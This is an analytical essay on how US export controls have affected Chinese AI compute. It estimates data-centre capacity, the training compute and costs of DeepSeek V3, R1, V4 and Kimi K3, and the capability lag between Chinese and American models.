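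SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre, and Horinger has 7 percent of its capacity. That ratio implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all the Huawei and officially imported chips in China at the end of 2025. Horinger is still smaller than the first Colossus was in September 2024, when it had 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but it expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

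Comparing Chinese and American sites by their electricity use is risky because compute per megawatt varies. Horinger has about 480 H100e for each megawatt its computing equipment draws, while OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had about 860 in March 2026.

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt data centre filled only with Chinese chips. Bloomberg's only source was an anonymous person who, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (2026), did not name the chip supplier or disclose the site's location, cost or construction timeline. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) attributes the same claim to unnamed people, who may or may not include Bloomberg's source, and adds that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

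The original claim was narrower than the headlines. ifeng's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg story, says that Z.ai had begun operating part of the centre and had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. Ten thousand Ascend 910Cs are about 7,700 H100e. Filling a gigawatt at Horinger's density would take around 480,000 H100e, or two-thirds of the compute in all the Ascend 910B and 910C chips that ChinaTalk counts through 2025. It's very unlikely that one mid-sized company got that much. As Tom's Hardware points out, China can put up the shell of such a site much faster than it can make the chips. The report is decent evidence that Z.ai has built on a large scale without Nvidia, but it doesn't yet justify adding a gigawatt's worth of chips to China's total.

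### A bigger stock, a smaller share

China's AI compute has grown rapidly under the controls. ChinaTalk's counts imply that Chinese buyers had acquired about 63,000 H100e of A100s and comparable AMD chips before October 2022. A800s and H800s added about 155,000 in the following year. By the end of 2025, on the same counts, China had about 1.8 million H100e within its borders, nearly 30 times the starting figure. The true multiple is lower because the starting figure omits older chips and early Chinese ones, but growth was still fast unless those omissions are very large.

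Computing capacity grew faster in the rest of the world than in China. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added worldwide each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, a country that doubles its purchases every year still loses a fifth of its share of new capacity annually. A 10 percent share would fall to about 5 percent after three years.

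Epoch AI finds that the largest American technology companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. The comparison starts in 2024 partly because Epoch AI has no data on Google's own chips before 2023, which would also inflate any Chinese share calculated for 2022. The trend seems to have continued, as King expected Chinese companies to own less than 5 percent as much compute as American ones in 2026.

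China's share of owned compute has declined, as the fixed-threshold argument predicted. Its proponents gave no figure for the total, so only the direction of their forecast can be scored. It is also unclear how much of the decline the threshold caused, because American companies spent far more on chips, and China restricted imports of the H20 when the US lifted its own restrictions on the chip in July 2025.

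China's purchases of AI compute surged after the 2022 export controls. It acquired more than twice as much compute from A800s and H800s in one year as it had from A100s in the preceding two. This counts against Allen's November 2022 forecast that the immediate consequences of the controls were all but certain to be disastrous for China, but it tests only part of the forecast, because Allen was writing mainly about chip factories.

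Schneider did better when he predicted that Chinese companies would look abroad for compute by about 2028. By early 2026 they were already renting at least several hundred thousand H100e abroad. If those chips count as Chinese, China's share of the world's compute is quite possibly no lower than it was in 2022. Testing that would require an estimate of how much Chinese companies were renting abroad in 2022, which none of the published totals includes.

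## What did DeepSeek's V3 and R1 disprove?

In December 2024 DeepSeek, which had far less compute than its American rivals, released a language model called V3 that roughly matched the best American models of mid-2024. A month later it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. The two models were strong evidence against forecasts that Chinese AI would stay years behind. They were almost no evidence against forecasts that China would have less compute, because V3 needed so little of it. V3 was also barely a test of the October 2023 rule, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal to buy until that month.

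### The surprise

DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual AI chips) for V3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that V3's level of capability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs", a remark the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 correctly answered 59 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 scored 90 percent on competition mathematics, well ahead of both, but Claude was better at fixing real software bugs.

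DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, only four months after OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how R1 was made. The team gave V3's base model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, coding, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Its accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This first version's answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so the team added worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1, which reached 79.8 percent.

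On January 27, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value. A popular explanation was that DeepSeek had shown AI companies didn't need so many chips.

### How much compute V3 took

During pre-training, the main stage of training, V3 processed 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Each active parameter takes about six FLOP per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore

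6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), gives a slightly higher figure of 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion from the formula. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The difference probably comes from the arithmetic of comparing tokens with one another, which the formula leaves out.

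DeepSeek's reported chip hours are also plausible. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens, which comes to 2,664,000 hours for all of pre-training, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. To do 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, each chip had to average 343 trillion FLOP per second. That is 35 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak of about 990 trillion, which is also the H100's peak. This speed is quite ordinary, since Meta's chips averaged almost exactly the same when it trained Llama 3.1 405B.

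Anyone who downloads V3 can count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used and how long the run took, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek told the truth. Even if every chip had run at its top 8-bit speed without a pause, which never happens, pre-training for the reported hours would have used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

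The other figures here are estimates by Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu (China) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI (US) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 12 |
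| Grok-3 | xAI (US) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 140 |

The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, so Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores. When Epoch AI tried the same method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek's previous model, V2, was 4.6 times too high. If GPT-4o was also unusually efficient, V3's advantage over it was much smaller than twelvefold. The Llama figure is reliable because Meta published the details, but Llama uses all its parameters for every token, which makes it compute-intensive to train.

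In early 2025 Allen argued, in the CSIS paper on DeepSeek, that V3's efficiency merely continued existing trends. Scharre's assumption that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months allows a rough check. At that rate, the compute needed to match GPT-4 would have fallen from 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^24 in the 21 months between GPT-4 and V3. V3 used about that much and was clearly better than GPT-4. But matching GPT-4o, released seven months before V3, would still have taken 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times what DeepSeek used. Even if compute needs fell fourfold a year, it would have taken 1.7 × 10^25. So V3 was probably ahead of the trend, unless the estimate of GPT-4o's training compute is several times too high.

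### The 5.6 million dollars

DeepSeek's famous cost figure for V3, $5.576 million, is the 2,788,000 chip hours of its full training multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. All but 124,000 of those hours went into pre-training. The rest went into later stages, such as teaching the model to handle longer texts.

The figure omits salaries, data, the purchase of the chips, and all the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek had disclosed this, but many people still took the number as the cost of building a leading AI model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, compared this to quoting one item from a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. They wrote that one of V3's main techniques alone had taken a team several months to develop.

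Patel and Kourabi's team estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That figure covers some 50,000 chips that DeepSeek shared with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and used for trading, research and serving customers as well as training, so it isn't the cost of V3 either. According to CSIS, the estimate included 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 of the much slower H20s. Together they are the equivalent of about 24,500 H100s, and V3's final training run used around 8 percent of that capacity. The breakdown relies on anonymous sources, and the H100s would have been contraband.

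R1 added little to the cost of training V3. When it came out, Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had not disclosed R1's compute in order to hide how many chips it had. A later version of the R1 paper reported 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price, which is about 5 percent of V3's cost. This figure again leaves out most of the preparatory work, for which Guo and colleagues used A100s and a smaller model. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 on banned H100s. This is possible, but the main runs used only 512 chips at a time, so DeepSeek did not need smuggled ones.

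### How DeepSeek saved compute

The biggest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. Much of the model consists of small networks called experts. For each token, a router selects 8 of 256 experts in a layer, and one additional expert processes every token. The model can therefore store a lot without using all of it for each token. V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token.

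DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The number of operations stays the same, but the chip can do them up to twice as fast, and the numbers take half the memory. Rounding errors can then build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek limited them by scaling the numbers in small blocks and adding up the results at higher precision. In trials on smaller models, the loss in accuracy was less than 0.25 percent. Leading American laboratories had already been training in 8-bit for some time, according to Patel's team, but they hadn't published models that showed others how.

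The technique that took months to develop compresses the model's attention memory. As a language model writes, it refers back to a set of numbers stored for each earlier token. V3 compresses these numbers to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a text of 100,000 tokens takes about 7 gigabytes instead of 52. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also helped with R1, whose training required the model to write huge numbers of long answers.

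Only the last method was a direct response to US rules. Nvidia had cut the speed of the H800's links between chips in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Slow links badly hamper mixture-of-experts models, because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's data crosses the slower network between servers once per server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. The traffic still occupied up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip. The analyst Ben Thompson saw these choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s, since it would have had little reason to go to such trouble with H100s.

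### What V3 and R1 refuted

The crudest claim, that China could not train large models at all, had already been disproved, and none of the main forecasters of 2022 and 2023 had made it. Zhipu released GLM-4 in January 2024, nearly a year before V3, and used almost four times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. V3 also left open whether China could train such models without American chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 percent of them on Western hardware.

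The forecast that China would be years behind in capability was clearly wrong, though it rested only partly on chips. In June 2023, Chinese models were reportedly two or three years behind, and Toner, Xiao and Ding expected no surge. Eighteen months later, V3 beat GPT-4o, a seven-month-old model, on most of the tests DeepSeek published, and R1 was about as good as o1 at reasoning. A lag of four to eight months is so much shorter than two years that the choice of tests hardly matters.

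The true lag may have been somewhat longer. Patel's team pointed out that DeepSeek had left out tests on which R1 did worse than o1, and that OpenAI had already shown results from a much stronger model, o3. They also thought that catching up in reasoning was easy at first because the method was new and small amounts of compute still brought large gains, and they expected the lag to grow.

DeepSeek may also have benefited from its rivals' models. OpenAI said it had indications of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. CSIS found the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models sometimes identified themselves as ChatGPT. But Guo and colleagues say that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek did not include them deliberately. That would explain the ChatGPT replies equally well. If DeepSeek did rely on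 distillation, V3 shows that a company can follow the leaders with little compute, but not that it could have led with so little. The forecast that China would be years behind would still be wrong, because it was about how good the models would be, regardless of how they were developed.

V3 and R1 did not refute the forecast that China would have less compute. In early 2025, xAI's Colossus had about a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek had used for V3, and xAI released Grok-3 a month after R1. DeepSeek soon suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that DeepSeek had run short of compute.

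### Which rule V3 tested

Allen concluded that DeepSeek's success "in large part reflects the lagging impact" of the flawed October 2022 controls. DeepSeek could buy its H800s legally, and the October 2023 rule was too recent to matter much. Under the fixed-threshold argument, even with perfect enforcement, a Chinese buyer would get about two-thirds as much new compute for the same money after 14 months. The rule would barely affect a company that had stocked up before the deadline.

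Allen is right about the 2023 rule, but he probably overstates the importance of the H800. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any export controls covered them. An A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 35 percent of peak speed those chips could have done V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in about 35 days. The run would have taken longer in practice, because A100s have no 8-bit mode and High-Flyer needed some of them for other work, but even at half that speed it would have taken ten weeks. A flawless rule in October 2022 would therefore not have prevented V3's final training run. It would have left DeepSeek with fewer chips for the experiments that made such an efficient run possible, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute those experiments took.

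### Did scarcity help?

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. Zhang thought the export controls had pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient and so spurred the innovation they were supposed to hold back.

Allen replied that every leading AI company was already pursuing efficiency, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed. He also asked how much further China might have got with unlimited chips. DeepSeek's methods mostly support Allen. Mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and a smaller attention memory save money on any chip. DeepSeek did restrict how tokens travel because of the H800, but this mainly recovered some of the speed that the export rule had taken away.

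V3's chip hours also give a rough idea of how much the slower links reduced performance. DeepSeek's H800s averaged the same speed as Meta's H100s, but DeepSeek did much of its work in an 8-bit mode with twice the peak speed. It therefore reached only about half as large a share of its chips' peak speed as Meta did. Some of that gap comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which would have slowed H100s as well. Still, the gap is compatible with the low end of the twofold to fourfold penalty that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had estimated.

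In July 2024, five months before V3, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". As chief executive, he had an obvious interest in getting the bans lifted, but DeepSeek's engineers also reported a limit. In a technical paper, Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network was designed for up to 16,384 chips but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over two thousand. They don't specify which constraints. If DeepSeek had filled the network and run it as efficiently, the same 54 days of training would have used about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training run.

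## How large are the biggest Chinese training runs now?

The biggest Chinese training runs of 2025 and 2026 probably took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4 in early 2023. The largest American run in Epoch AI's tables, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Forecasters who expected a wide gap in training compute were right that China would be behind. But the runs for most leading American models were probably much smaller than Grok 4's, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average.

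### Estimating a Chinese run

The formula that gave V3's compute, six FLOP for each active parameter and each token, also works for its successor. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, gives the larger version, V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and 33 trillion tokens of pre-training:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times as much as V3. The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which added about 13 percent for V3 and probably adds less for V4, since DeepSeek redesigned that part of the model to save compute. It also leaves out post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason, write code and follow instructions. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is about 40 percent higher than the formula gives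 for K2's pre-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields before merging them into one, so its post-training can't have been trivial. Adding 40 percent to the V4-Pro figure gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The estimate also implies a plausible amount of hardware. If DeepSeek had used H800s running as fast as they did for V3, pre-training V4-Pro would have taken 7.9 million chip hours. Ten thousand chips could do that in about 33 days.

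Training compute is harder to estimate for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, because the company doesn't appear to have disclosed the number of training tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced it as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, "open" meaning that anyone can download it. The Kimi Team's technical report, also called *Kimi K3*, puts the active parameters at 104.2 billion, more than twice V4-Pro's. If K3 processed as few tokens as K2 did, its pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as V4-Pro's. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would have taken 2.1 × 10^25, and with 60 trillion, 3.8 × 10^25.

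The table's figures for V4-Pro and K3 come from this arithmetic and cover pre-training only. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) gives K2's token count, and the other compute estimates are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters (total / active) | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, July 2026 | 2.78 trillion / 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low; 1–4 × 10^25 is plausible |
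| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, September 2025 | about 1 trillion / unknown | unknown | 1.5 × 10^25 | "Speculative" (Epoch AI) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, June 2026 | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Good for pre-training; up to 1.4 × 10^25 in all |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, April 2025 | 235 billion / 22 billion | about 36 trillion (implied by the estimate) | 4.8 × 10^24 | "Likely" (Epoch AI) |
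| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, November 2025 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | "Likely" (Epoch AI) |

None of these runs is clearly larger than the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, a 2024 model. The biggest Chinese runs may have hardly grown in two years, the Doubao-pro estimate may be too high, or ByteDance and Alibaba may have since trained something larger without publishing the details. Growth has been fast among companies that do publish details. Moonshot's pre-training compute rose about sevenfold in the year between K2 and K3, if the assumed token count for K3 is right.

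The total number of parameters is a poor guide to compute. K3 has about 2.7 times as many parameters as K2 but does more than three times the arithmetic per token. DeepSeek has instead reduced the arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates at most 16 billion parameters per token and, in DeepSeek's own tests, matches the base version of V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. If both were trained on the same number of tokens, the Flash model needed at most a third of the compute. The size of a country's largest training run may therefore be only weakly related to the quality of its best model.

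### The American side

Estimates of American runs are less reliable, because the leading companies don't publish parameter or token counts. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26, and labels both figures "speculative". It has put Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10^26 in one table and 4.6 × 10^26 in another.

In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, also said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many took far less. That limit covers post-training as well, as the pseudonymous backslashN noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). McCandlish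 added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure.

Vladimir Nesov, who regularly estimates the size of AI models on the same forum, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. After the announcement, he halved his guess for the amount of hardware. He also pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have exceeded the limit. One of his calculations assumes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

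| American run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Kimi K3 at 2.1 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | 3 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26, disclosed | under 5 |
| Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10^26, Nesov's supposition | 14 |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 3.5–4.6 × 10^26 | 17–22 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26, speculative | 24 |

Nesov's old figure for the Opus models put them at fourteen times K3's training compute. For most Claude models, the gap is now less than fivefold. These multiples are uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction because K3's token count is unknown, so Grok 4's run was somewhere between 13 and 52 times the size of K3's.

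Anthropic had a reason to publicise the low figure. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for regulating frontier models, and since June 2026 the company has argued that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25. Record-setting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are a good argument for that change. But regulators or outside evaluators could easily expose a false figure, and there's little reason to doubt the one Anthropic gave. However, it applies only to Anthropic and gives no reason to lower the estimates for xAI.

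The gap has still widened since 2024, when the largest American runs other than xAI's were only about 1.5 times the size of Doubao-pro's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the gap in training compute has grown, "though not dramatically so". Heim forecast that China's largest runs wouldn't fall steadily behind under the 2022 rule, and the little evidence from that period is consistent with that. Zhipu's GLM-4 used more than half as much compute as GPT-4, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

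Scharre's 2024 projection was less accurate about absolute size. Interpolating between his figures for 2024 and 2027 gives about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP for the world's largest run in 2026, and about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP for a developer spending the same money on 2020-era chips. K3 used perhaps a sixteenth of the second figure, and no public estimate of an American run comes near the first. His assumptions imply a sevenfold penalty for using the older chips in 2026, which is well within the range in the table. This only weakly supports his model, because the range is wide and Chinese developers had much better chips than his scenario allowed.

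### Where the rest of the compute goes

American companies own more than twenty times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, but their biggest training runs are only five to fifteen times as large. This is mostly because a final training run uses only a small part of a company's compute.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly the following year, according to disclosures they made when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimate that the training runs that produced released models accounted for 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic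 data (training material written by models) and models that were never released.

OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million, MiniMax's $32 million and Z.ai's $27 million. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute but only 15 times as much on final runs. Compared with Z.ai, it spent 23 times as much on research compute and 18 times as much on final runs. The MiniMax comparison depends heavily on a video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only put between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, final runs would be about 12 percent of MiniMax's research compute spending, close to the share at the other two companies, and most of the narrowing between the two ratios would disappear.

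Serving customers takes another large share of compute, which these research budgets exclude. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip prices and efficiency, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million, or 1 to 6 percent of that quarter's spending. National totals include even more compute unrelated to frontier training. Epoch AI estimates that the leading American AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

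The same arithmetic gives a cost of $25 million to $120 million for pre-training K3. Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026, according to *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The company could clearly have paid for a final run several times larger. A lack of available chips better explains why it didn't, because the chips also had to run experiments and serve customers. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, subscribers complained that a few complicated tasks used up their monthly allowance. 虎嗅网's *KIMI之殇* (2026) describes research and customers competing for the same chips, and reports that daily token use in China had nearly quadrupled in the six months to June.

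If a developer concentrates its few chips on one big training run, the shortage may mainly limit the experiments behind its next model. Figures for final runs would not show this.

### The capability lag

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

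Much of that variation comes from release dates. In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that scored 145.3, about three months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level in April. (This lag is slightly below Epoch AI's minimum, probably because the scores have changed since.) The strongest Chinese models that autumn, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, also scored about 145. The lag grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model appears, so by the end of December it was more than eight months.

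The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives Qwen3-Max an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. A score at the bottom of that interval would put it behind an OpenAI model from January 2025, and a score at the top would have made it the best model in the world when it came out. An average over three years is much more reliable than any single score.

For 2026, most of the evidence comes from developers' own tests. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the leading models at reasoning. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overall but fell short of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, close to the score of Anthropic's September model, Opus 5.5. These figures would put the lag at one to six months, but the true average lag is probably longer because developers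 choose which tests to publish.

Comparisons of released models also leave out American companies' unreleased models. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic's released models had gained 9.5 points in the five months to November, so at that rate the unreleased model was three or four months ahead. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but nobody has published scores for them.

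Even a 14-month lag is well short of the two to three years that Scharre predicted for 2027 under airtight controls, and it is also shorter than the lag that Chinese researchers described to Toner, Xiao and Ding in 2023.

### Why the lag is so short

Scharre's assumption about efficiency shows how much there is to explain. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, and both countries use the same methods, a developer with *g* times less compute should trail by

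8.4 × log2(*g*) months

A fivefold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of about 20 months, and a 24-fold gap to about 39. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of only 1.8 times. If the compute needed falls faster, by a factor of four a year, a fivefold gap corresponds to a lag of 14 months, still twice the seven-month average.

Part of the answer is probably that the relevant gap was always smaller than 24-fold. Grok 3 used about a hundred times as much compute as the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3, but scored only 138.7 on Epoch AI's index to V3's 136.5, and their intervals overlap. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were inefficient for their size. Post-training also weakens the link between a large run and a strong model. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of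 the index. GPT-4.5 had better pre-training than any of them and scored 137. A company that learned the new method of post-training could skip several steps of ordinary scaling, and DeepSeek learned it within months.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether each of the other explanations helps companies with little compute more than it helps their rivals, since a technique that both use does not change the gap between them.

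Published methods help Chinese companies a great deal. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces three features of K3 to DeepSeek's papers: its compressed attention memory, its way of spreading work among experts, and its division of those experts into shared and specialised ones. DeepSeek in turn adopted Muon, a training algorithm that Moonshot had used for K2, for V4. Sharing methods lets each company avoid repeating many of the other's experiments. The Kimi Team credits its improvements since K2 with a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. But American companies can read these papers too, and Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research compute for experiments, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

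Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models more than the reverse, so this is a better candidate. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that these may have contained about 100 billion tokens, whereas about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to other models. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8. The smallest version scored only 28.9, so a weak base model limits what the method can do. Epoch AI guesses that the method narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it, but calls the evidence patchy.

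American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its own model.

Talent explains less. Chinese companies clearly have excellent researchers. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said that being unable to simply scale up compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". But American companies were also pursuing efficiency, and they had more compute to test ideas with. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs, and thinks the two American companies probably have the best researchers overall.

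The lag may also be longer than the index suggests because Chinese developers concentrate on well-known tests. Cyber security results provide some evidence for this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in a long attack scenario K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the scenario once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so those results reflect the models' capabilities rather than what ordinary users get. However, K3 came first on WebDev Arena, where people choose between two websites without knowing which models built them. That test is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions, though it measures a much narrower skill.

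Training on the outputs of American models and a smaller gap in effective compute probably explain most of China's progress. If so, much of that progress depends on American companies continuing to release their best models to the public. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, has warned that the real gap may be widening.

### Training on Chinese chips

This progress would be less relevant to the controls if Chinese companies could train their largest models on Huawei's chips. Training models is harder than running them for customers because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. Slow connections between chips, immature software and frequent faults can delay the entire run.

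In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a successor to R1 on Ascend chips, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then reportedly went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascends for inference. The report is consistent with what Epoch AI expects of Huawei's software, but it covers only one attempt and doesn't establish whether the chips, the software or DeepSeek's inexperience with them caused the failure.

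Researchers have since used Ascends for at least part of the training process. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training the DeepSeek-V4 models on an Ascend SuperPOD, a system of many closely linked Huawei chips. The researchers adjusted all of the models' parameters, which is much more demanding than the common practice of adjusting only a few. But they started with models that DeepSeek had already pre-trained, so they skipped the longest stage of training.

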